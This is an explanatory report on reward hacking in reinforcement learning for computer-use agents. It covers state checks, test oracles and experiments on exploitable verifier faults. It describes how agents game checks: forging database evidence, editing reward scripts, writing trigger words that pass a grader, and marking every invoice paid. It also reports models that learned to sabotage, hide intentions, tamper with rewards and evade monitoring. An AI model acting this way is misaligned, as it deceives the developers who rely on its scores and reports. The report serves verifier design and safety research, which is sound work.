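# Reward hacking when an agent's success is checked by the state it leaves behind

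## How computer-use agents are rewarded for the state they leave behind

Computer-use agents are AI models that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through commands and application interfaces. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the scoring program runs after the agent has stopped, inspects the files, databases or application settings on the machine, and returns a reward if they look right, regardless of how the agent did the work. Such a program is a state check, which papers also call a verifier, grader or evaluator.

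Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. State checks leave room for it because a check covers only a few facts about a machine, while the person who wanted the task done cares about many more. Software testers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

### The parts of a training task

A computer task for reinforcement learning needs three parts that fit together, whereas a mathematics problem needs a question and an answer. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) writes the three parts as a triple (t, s, r). The instruction t is a request in ordinary language. The starting state s is a computer with particular files, messages and open windows, which the training system can restore as often as needed. The reward function r takes the computer's final state and returns a number between 0 and 1.

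CUA-Gym is a dataset of 32,112 such tasks. They run in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications modelled on products such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues built imitations because real websites require logins, limit traffic and change between visits, so nobody can reset one to exactly the same state for every attempt. Each imitation stores its data under a session identifier, so many copies of the agent can use it at once without seeing each other's changes. Coding agents wrote the starting states and the reward functions. The main alternative to such a reward function is a model judge, a language or vision-language model that grades the attempt. It can grade almost any task, but Wang and colleagues argue that its mistakes destabilise training.

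After training on 10,858 of the tasks, two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family improved on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work. The smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the larger, with 397 billion, rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. Gains were smaller on the WebArena benchmark, whose websites do not appear in the training set. The smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%. Before reinforcement learning, the models had imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that stage left the smaller model at about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, so its improvement there came from the rewards. Each of the largest runs used a single random seed. OSWorld-Verified also uses state checks for grading, so any faults in those checks affect its scores.

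### One attempt, from reset to reward

One CUA-Gym task asks the agent to make the code editor VS Code treat .config files as JSON and .tmpl files as HTML. The training system sends the instruction to a router, which picks an idle machine from a pool of 2,000 virtual machines and restores its snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. A setup script then writes five sample files into a folder, deletes any file associations already in the editor's settings, and opens the editor.

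The model then receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The machine carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished, or for at most 100 steps. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

The reward script then opens the editor's settings file, strips out the comments and parses what remains. It adds 0.35 if the file contains any file associations, another 0.35 if .config files map to JSON, and 0.30 if .tmpl files map to HTML. Afterward, the virtual machine goes back to a clean snapshot.

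Nothing else on the machine affects the score. An agent that used the settings menu would earn 1.0, and so would an agent that replaced the whole settings file with the two associations and deleted all the user's other preferences. An agent that associated an unrelated file type with an unrelated language would earn 0.35.

A rollout's reward matters only relative to the rewards of other rollouts of the same task. Wang and colleagues keep 16 rollouts of each task and subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If four rollouts score 1 and twelve score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then shifts the model towards what it did in the four successes. If all 16 rollouts score the same, the group has no effect on the model.

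### How an OSWorld check works

CUA-Gym stores its tasks in the format of an older benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. To check a task, a getter fetches evidence from the machine's final state, such as a file, a setting or the text in a window. An evaluator function then uses that evidence to decide whether the agent succeeded. The tasks use 134 different evaluator functions.

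OSWorld explains the format with one complete task. A user wants the web page open in Chrome saved to the desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins. The setup starts Chrome with a debugging port open and loads the page, a post on a researcher's blog. When the agent stops, one getter copies the PDF from a fixed path on the virtual machine's desktop. Another getter produces a second PDF from the same web address, and the function compare_pdfs compares the two. The task file lists the chance of the environment changing as "medium" because the blog's owner might edit the post.

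What a getter fetches depends on the application:

- For LibreOffice, an office suite, it fetches the finished document. The evaluator compares the document with a reference copy or looks for one property, such as the page style.
- For Thunderbird, an email program, it reads files in the user's profile folder.
- For Chrome, an automation library queries the running browser through the debugging port.
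- For VS Code, Xie and colleagues read the settings file or call an extension that they wrote to report the editor's internal state.

Some evidence of success is not saved to a file. If the task is to draft an email and leave it unsent, the check reads the composing window through the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that operating systems provide for assistive software. Other checks must first save the open document or restart the application, because an unsaved change exists only in memory. Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they ask for features the software lacks, and the agent earns the reward by declaring them infeasible.

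Xie and colleagues spent about two hours on each check and more than 400 hours on four rounds of review before releasing OSWorld in April 2024. Users still found around 300 problems over the following 15 months. XLANG Lab reports in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that the repair took about ten people two months, and that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". Wang and colleagues report their scores on the repaired version. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the original tasks, compared with 72.36% for people who had not used the software before. The maintainers released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

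### Test oracles and their faults

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that draws on 694 publications, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. Tools for generating test inputs improved greatly over the decades the survey covers, but determining what the program should have done with each input proved harder to automate. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. When every automated method falls short, the last resort is for a person to judge the output.

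Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* discusses programs for which no oracle exists or using one is impractical. One option is what Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately to do the same job. Testers give both programs the same input and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but they can match even when both are wrong.

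The survey's definitions are broad enough to cover state checks. Barr and colleagues say a tester can act on a system by setting its database contents or resetting it, and can observe the state of a database. For a computer-use agent, the reset and the instruction are the inputs, the final state of the machine is the output, and the state check is the oracle.

Barr and colleagues also make precise what it means for an oracle to be wrong. Let *a* be a record of what went into the system and what came out, and let D(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts it. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then:

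- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*): everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*): it accepts everything that is correct.

In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete. It is unsound when it passes a wrong result, which is a false positive. The wiped settings file in the VS Code task is an example, at least if the user wanted to keep the other preferences. It is incomplete when it fails a correct result, which is a false negative. (Testers who think of a test as an alarm sometimes swap the two terms.) XLANG Lab found many false negatives in OSWorld. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document that had an empty line between them. Some agents also changed the spacing of the empty line, and others didn't. Both readings were reasonable, but the check accepted only one. Other checks rejected spreadsheet formulas that did the same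 job as the reference formula but were written differently.

Such errors come from different kinds of weakness in the oracle. A partial oracle tests only some of what correctness requires, so some wrong results pass. The VS Code check is partial because it examines only one entry in one file. Barr and colleagues use "partial oracle" a little differently, for an oracle that can give answers for only some inputs.

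A flaky oracle can give different verdicts on the same result. Several OSWorld checks depended on live websites, and when a site redesigned its pages or added a test to block bots, the check could no longer find the expected content. Timing can also make a task unreliable. One OSWorld task asks the agent to paste a picture at the cursor, and the setup script places the cursor on the ninth line of a document by pressing the down-arrow key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. When the word processor had not finished loading, the keystrokes did not move the cursor as intended, and the task began in the wrong state.

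A spoofable oracle relies on evidence, code or an expected answer that the agent can read or alter. Computer-use tasks are prone to this because the agent and the evidence are often on the same machine. Some OSWorld tasks require the agent to have the machine's administrator password, according to the project's site.

### What changes when the oracle trains the agent

An ordinary program does not search for gaps in its tests. If a sorting routine has a bug that no test covers, the bug remains, but the gap in the tests does not make the routine any worse. A weak test suite can therefore be useful for years.

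Training removes that protection because it reinforces whatever passes the check. A full run by Wang and colleagues had 1,000 updates, each using 128 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, for a total of about two million graded attempts. A shortcut that appears in one attempt in a thousand would appear about 2,000 times even if its frequency never grew, and each time the check rewards it, the algorithm tends to make it more frequent. How fast this happens depends on the kind of error in the check, but the direction is the same.

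In the same runs, training also produced a harmless change that nobody had asked for. The reward function had no term for speed, yet the smaller model went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its rollouts became 33 to 45% shorter with no loss of success. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, since rollouts that ran out of steps earned less than those that finished, and the algorithm therefore favoured whatever saved steps. Where a check has a gap, the same pressure favours earning the reward without doing the work.

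An agent can exploit a check in two ways, which need different fixes. It can satisfy a weak check without satisfying the request, using ordinary actions that any user of the software might take. The check works as its author wrote it, so the fix is to write a better one. The agent can also tamper with the check itself by editing the script that computes the reward, finding and copying the expected answer, or forging the record that the script reads. Adding conditions to the script will not help much if the agent can rewrite it, so the fix is to put the script and its evidence out of the agent's reach.

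Overwriting a settings file may be tampering in one task and a legitimate solution in another, since many experienced users edit that file by hand. A check based only on the final state gives both the same score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are the same for a clean edit and a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state.

### An invented task: invoice 1042

An invented example makes these faults easier to compare. A company keeps its accounts in a web application, and the agent is told to "mark invoice 1042 as paid, dated 3 March, and send the customer one receipt". The application stores its data in three tables.

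| Table | Contents | At the start | After a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoices | number, customer, amount, status, payment date | 1041, 1042 and 1043 are "open", with no payment date | 1042 is "paid", dated 3 March; 1041 and 1043 are still "open" |
| outbox | recipient, type of message, invoice number | empty | one receipt for invoice 1042, addressed to its customer |
| change log | time, user, table, row, old value, new value | empty | entries for the new status, the payment date and the receipt |

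The application adds a row to the change log whenever someone changes something through its screens. A developer in a hurry might write this first check:

```
status = query("SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE number = 1042")
reward = 1 if status == "paid" else 0
```

It looks sensible. The status is the first thing that the instruction mentions, a single query can read it, and the check returns 0 on the starting state and 1 after a correct attempt. But wrong results pass it too:

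1. The agent opens the invoice, sets the status to "paid" and stops. The application fills in today's date instead of 3 March, and the customer never gets a receipt.
2. The agent ticks the box that selects every invoice on the page and clicks "mark as paid". Invoice 1042 is now paid, and so, according to the books, are 1041 and 1043, whose customers still owe the money.
3. The agent finds a way to send commands to the database and writes the word "paid" into the row directly. The application never handles a payment, so the outbox and the change log stay empty.

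The first two need only ordinary clicks. In the third the agent has forged the one piece of evidence that the check reads.

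## Which errors in the check do most damage in training

The most damaging error in a state check is a false positive that the agent can learn to produce. Random errors mostly slow training down. False negatives usually do too, though the agent may pick up odd habits to avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared 58 studies of faulty checks and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Nearly all the training experiments used mathematics or programming, where a researcher can score each answer with a better check alongside the faulty one.

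### A simple model of noise

Suppose a check passes a wrong result with probability *a* and fails a correct one with probability *b*. Over many rollouts, correct results earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong results earn *a*. Training learns from the difference:

J = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, Youden's index (J) is the average reward for correct results minus the average reward for wrong ones. A perfect check has J = 1. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 15%, correct results earn 0.85 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so J is 0.80 and the learning signal has four-fifths of its full strength. A check that passes results at random has J = 0 and gives no learning signal. If J is negative, wrong results earn more on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

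Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of a whole training run. They studied GRPO, a common algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward, as in the CUA-Gym example, and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the rollout's advantage. On average, the advantage of correct results exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If *p* is the model's current chance of a wrong result and η is a learning rate, then in the simplest case

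d*p*/d*t* = −η · (J/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J determines which way *p* moves. When J is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and noise changes only how long that takes.

The standard deviation of the rewards also affects the speed of training. The check with J = 0.80 gives about 80% of a perfect check's signal when half of the rollouts are wrong, but only about 44% when 5% are wrong, because its false negatives still add variance to the rewards of correct rollouts. Progress late in training is therefore slower than you would expect from J alone.

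The model assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the agent sometimes succeeds, and that errors depend only on whether the result is correct. Under that last assumption, a wrong result that looks nearly right is no more likely to pass than an empty one. Many state checks violate this assumption. The hurried check for invoice 1042, for example, passes every wrong result in which the status is "paid" and fails every other wrong result, so its false positive rate depends on what the agent does. The rate is low while the agent mostly gets lost in menus, but becomes high once the agent has learned which wrong attempts pass, even though the check hasn't changed.

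### One false positive in a group of eight

Suppose the agent attempts the invented invoice task eight times. Two attempts do everything right, and a third sets the status to "paid" but leaves the wrong date, which the hurriedly written check passes. Three attempts therefore earn 1 and five earn 0, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ 1.29, so training reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as each correct one.

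| Verdicts on eight rollouts, two of them correct | Average reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong rollout passes | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct rollout fails | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The false positive moves the wrong attempt from −0.58 to +1.29 and weakens the reinforcement of the two correct attempts. A false negative does less harm here. It gives one correct attempt a mild penalty of −0.38, but the other gets +2.65 and may have used much the same actions.

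Hard tasks are more vulnerable to false passes. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong but the check passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and training has no correct attempt to reinforce. Long computer tasks may produce many such groups early in training, when real successes are rare.

Partial credit does not avoid the problem. If one rollout earns 0.35 for a nearly irrelevant change and the other seven earn 0, dividing by the standard deviation still gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward. An algorithm that only subtracts the average would give it about +0.31.

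### What random errors cost

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python problems. They ran each program against a test suite and flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
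|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model collapses once J turns negative. But training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean run.

Other experiments found even more tolerance of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. With correct rewards, the score reached 75.9%.

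That tolerance depends on the model and the training set-up. In the same work, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, also covered by Gupta and Joshi, found that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed period with a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the model's error rate settles above zero, at a level that depends on J, so further training may not close the gap.

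It is also unclear whether random false positives do more damage than random false negatives. In the table above they do, at J = 0.3. Arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gave mixed results. A small Qwen model ended at 82.2% when the check passed half of all wrong answers at random, and at 84.1% when it failed half of all correct answers. For a larger model, OLMo3-7B, the order reversed, with 87.4% under false positives and 80.0% under false negatives. The reason to worry about false positives first is therefore that an agent can exploit them, deliberately or by habit.

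### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, but it can't influence a random error. To study the difference, they planted faults in an otherwise correct check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty check passed any answer containing the word "python". Others passed any answer containing "Certainly", or any number within 10% of the correct result.

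They trained each model for 500 steps and then measured how often a single attempt was correct:

| Fault in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

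The smaller model began at about 20% accuracy, so the "python" fault left it far worse than no training would have. The model replaced its arithmetic with text that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and this earned a reward every time. With the "Certainly" fault, the model put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Its accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because once every answer passes, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward.

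Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage, together with how often the model produces the trigger before training, to predict which outcome the trigger leads to. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that a perfect check would have given the answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest.

Researchers tried dozens of three-word phrases as triggers for reward. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and accuracy ended at 2%. "To the result" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and accuracy stalled at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer, at 5.9%, and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The model learned to do the sums without using that phrase, and accuracy reached 89%.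 A rare and unhelpful trigger can therefore disappear before training reinforces it.

Models can also stop exploiting a trigger that works only some of the time. When the word "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a correct check. This is probably because correct answers were always rewarded, so honest work earned more than the trigger as the models improved. Builders cannot rely on this, because most gaps in a state check can be exploited every time.

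Whether a fault matters also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault did it no harm. A check that has been safe for one agent may fail with another that behaves differently.

A lower error rate does not always make a check safer. Egashira and colleagues changed a check that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the models did worse than with the original check, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed them towards over- or underestimating.

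Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. One check rejected every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly everything at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A false negative that covers every possible solution is more serious, since the agent then has no rewarded solution to learn. In a computer task, the equivalent is a check that accepts no correct final state.

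### A leaky test suite that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied faults that already existed in MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, rather than artificially planted triggers. The original problems have about three tests each, and many wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of one model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some with the original tests and others with the extra tests, and used five random seeds for each. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the margin for a harmful result in advance.

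After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward. On held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, they were 0.20 points behind. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well inside the registered margin of 1.5 points. So the weak tests inflated the training reward but hardly changed real ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged about 48% of them to be truly wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or inputs outside the problem's specification. False positives' share of the rewarded programs changed little during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

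The way advantages are computed within a group explains part of this. When a wrong program and a correct one both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. All the positive advantage goes to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. Even then, there was no common trick to learn. On the problem that produced the most persistent false rewards, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake.

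Zhang found the same flat or falling pattern in two other model families, and a longer run of 800 steps showed no growth. But all the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model trained for longer might find a pattern that these missed.

### Optimistic verifiers

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A program allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the target domain. A language model must then explain the decision by citing the facts that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of facts, so a computer can work out which facts caused each decision.

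One faulty check rewarded an explanation if the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. It ignored irrelevant facts, so citing nearly everything was a safe way to pass. During training, the number of facts the model cited rose from about six to between seven and nine. In one run, the average reward from the faulty check ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact reward reached 0.871 on average.

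Arunkumar and colleagues call such a check optimistic because it scores explanations above their true value, and they call checks that score them too low pessimistic. They measured how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, and how much true score the trained model lost. For the same amount of misranking, models trained with optimistic checks lost 2.3 times as much true score as those trained with pessimistic ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A check with one outdated rule did almost no harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

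The main experiment was repeated in ten settings with different models and software. The optimistic check did damage in all ten, and in seven the loss was more than twice its standard error. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

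The original runs also included a check that tested only whether the model's decision was correct. Nearly every rollout passed, so 137 of 150 training steps had no signal, and the explanations did not improve. A state check that tests only something the agent already gets right would waste a run in the same way.

### Why these results do not conflict

Random flips, leaky tests and planted triggers all produce false positives, but a model learns something different from each. A random flip rewards whatever the model happened to do, which varies from one flip to the next. The leaky MBPP tests rewarded particular mistakes on particular problems. The word "python" and the padded explanations worked on every problem, so each reward strengthened the same habit.

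Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. By that definition, most false positives in MBPP were not exploitable by the small models Zhang trained. The definition also explains why a check with 20% random false positives can be safer than one with a rare but repeatable gap. The false positive rate before training counts only mistakes the model already makes.

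Arunkumar and colleagues note that Mitsuhashi and colleagues injected errors into school-level mathematics problems and found false negatives more damaging than false positives, contrary to the Python result at J = 0.3. The mathematics and Python experiments both used random errors, so neither contradicts the evidence on exploitable errors.

### What this means for computer use

Gupta and Joshi found no controlled training studies of faulty checks for agents. The evidence for agents consists of audits and of incidents such as the training run in which an agent exploited the verifier of Gaia2, a benchmark of assistant tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The exact losses in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about a large computer-use agent.

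The group arithmetic carries over to computer use because it depends only on the rewards. The distinction between random and exploitable errors should carry over too, but computer use probably has more exploitable errors. A check that reads files or a database usually gives the same result each time it sees the same state, so an agent that finds a gap in the check can exploit it repeatedly. Checks also share code, as in OSWorld, so a habit that exploits a flaw in one evaluator function may work on every task that uses it.

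The wrong attempts at the invented invoice task can be ranked in this way:

- **Leaving the wrong date and sending no receipt** is a mistake that an untrained agent will probably make often. Attempts that set the status are also closer to success than attempts that get lost, so the likely result is a plateau. The agent learns to set the status and never learns the rest.
- **Marking every invoice as paid** is also easy to reach, and it works for any invoice on the page. It resembles the padded explanations, because the check ignores everything extra. It does more harm to the company than a missing receipt, but the reward is the same.
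- **Writing to the database directly** may be rare at first and could disappear, as "Let me verify" did. But if the agent finds it early and real successes are scarce, it offers a single method that works on every task of this type.

A builder should therefore start with the shortcuts the agent already takes and those that would work across many tasks. Rare mistakes specific to one task can usually wait, unless they would be dangerous in real use.

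The experiments closest to the database shortcut use programming tasks in which the model can overwrite the tests. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six models then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance only stalled. Computer-use agents, including the CUA-Gym models, often go through a similar imitation stage. If developers select the examples with a weak check, the agent can learn the shortcut before reinforcement learning begins.

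### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic had used those environments to develop its Claude models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do these other things.

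Anthropic found that when the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely, as the title of The Decoder's article indicates.

Attempts to repeat the study have partly succeeded. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the effect but no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. A reader commenting on the paper pointed out that misalignment was low in every test except one in which the model could frame a colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide.

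Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. They hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to its level in those runs. Jose and Stastny also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

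In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This suggests that it had learned to pursue reward wherever it saw a way to earn it, rather than becoming harmful in general.

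*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) supports that reading. It compares how strongly a model responds to beliefs about what a grader rewards with how strongly it responds to beliefs about what the developers want. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to reward hack gave more weight to the grader, relative to the developers, than the original models did, even though the test material never mentioned the exploits they had learned. The shift was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

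These models all learned to cheat mainly on programming tasks, often with hints. Nobody has yet shown misalignment spreading in the same way in an agent that learned to leave a wrong date on an invoice. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts, and that the spread of misalignment may depend on the model treating its behaviour as cheating. The success of inoculation prompts also suggests this. If that is right, shortcuts that involve tampering with a check carry a risk beyond lost accuracy, while ordinary mistakes that a weak check happens to reward may not.

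## Choosing what the check reads

Many gaps in a check come from the evidence it reads. The hurried check for invoice 1042 reads one field of one table, so a missing receipt can't change its result, however carefully the developer words the condition. Before writing conditions, a developer has to decide what the check will read. The options are saved files and database records, the application's programming interface, the structure and address of a web page, the screen, the agent's own report, or a model judge that reads the whole attempt.

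### How much of an interface to inspect

Testers of graphical programs studied a version of this choice long before computer-use agents existed. In *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?*, Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan (2003) compared 11 oracles on four office programs that University of Maryland students had written. They describe an interface as a set of triples (*w*, *p*, *v*), where *w* is a widget such as a button or text field, *p* is one of its properties, and *v* is that property's value. A Cancel button has triples such as (Button1, Caption, Cancel) and (Button1, Enabled, TRUE).

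The oracles differed in how many triples they compared with the expected ones. The narrowest compared only the widget that the latest action had used. Wider ones compared the active window, all visible windows, or every window in the program. Most made the comparison after each action, but one compared every window only after the last action.

Memon and colleagues made 100 copies of each program, planted one fault in each, and ran 600 automatically generated tests on every copy. They ran each test on the original program and recorded the state of the interface as the expected result.

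*Designing and comparing automated test oracles for GUI-based software applications* (Xie and Memon, 2007) found that the choice of oracle significantly affects both the resources a test uses and its power to find faults. The narrowest oracle found a very small share of the faults. In almost every program, detection improved as the oracle widened to all visible windows, but adding the remaining windows made no significant difference. Wider comparisons took longer, and storage needs jumped when the oracle expanded from the active window to all visible windows. The oracle that inspected everything once, at the end, used little time and storage, and its results were comparable to those of the most resource-intensive oracle.

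These results favour the usual state check, which inspects the machine after the agent stops. But Memon and colleagues knew the right value of every widget because each test was a fixed list of actions. An agent chooses its own route, so many properties can vary without anything being wrong, and the builder has to decide which ones matter. Even with fixed actions, the researchers had to ignore widget positions because windows opened in a different place each time. They also modelled their faults on ordinary programming mistakes, which don't adapt to the oracle as an agent in training does.

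A single inspection at the end also misses anything the agent did and then undid. The result can depend on when the check runs, as it does for one check in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser.

### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved files and database records | Exact values, including those that no screen displays | Unsaved changes, and how the result looks | Little to run, but someone must learn the storage format and follow its changes |
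| Application interfaces | The live state, often including unsaved changes | Anything the interface does not expose | Separate code for each application, which usually has to be running |
| Page structure and URLs | Text, form fields and the current location | Data on the server that the page has not loaded | Little to run, but frequent repairs when a site changes |
| The screen | Layout, alignment and appearance | Hidden panels, formulas, scrolled-off text and earlier screens | A call to a vision model, or a fragile comparison of images |
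| The agent's own report | Answers that the user asked for, and claims that a task is impossible | Whether the report is true | Almost nothing |
| A model judge reading the whole attempt | Actions, screenshots, the final answer and their meaning | Any state that never appeared in the record | Many model calls for each attempt |

An application's own interface is convenient to check through, but it can hide the application's mistakes. Suppose the accounts program saved every payment date one day early and added the day back when displaying it. A check that read the date through the program would get 3 March, while the database held 2 March. Page addresses are even weaker evidence. If the browser ends on the page for invoice 1042, the agent has opened the invoice but may not have saved anything.

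The agent's report is sometimes the product itself, as when a user asks a question. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent that looked up a research paper and reported a 6.2% improvement in image captioning. The abstract, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%, so a check of the report alone would miss the error. In another attempt, the agent found the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never listed them in its answer, which a check of only the pages visited would miss.

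### Reading the state with code

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built state checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent lists the kinds of state that the program keeps, such as documents, preferences, bookmarks and history. It then matches each kind with the most reliable way of reading it:

- For browsers, this is often the remote debugging interface.
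- For office documents, it is LibreOffice's programming interface or the saved file.
- For settings and profiles, it is often an SQLite database, a small database that the program keeps in a single file.
- Some checks use D-Bus, the system that Linux desktop programs use to exchange messages, or the accessibility tree.

The coding agent writes a command for each fact that a task might require checking, such as whether a photo has a certain tag. It tests the commands against the running application, using cases that should pass and cases that should fail. Each application has about 18 commands, and a typical task has seven checks. Where unsaved work would be a problem, the system tries to save it before the checks run.

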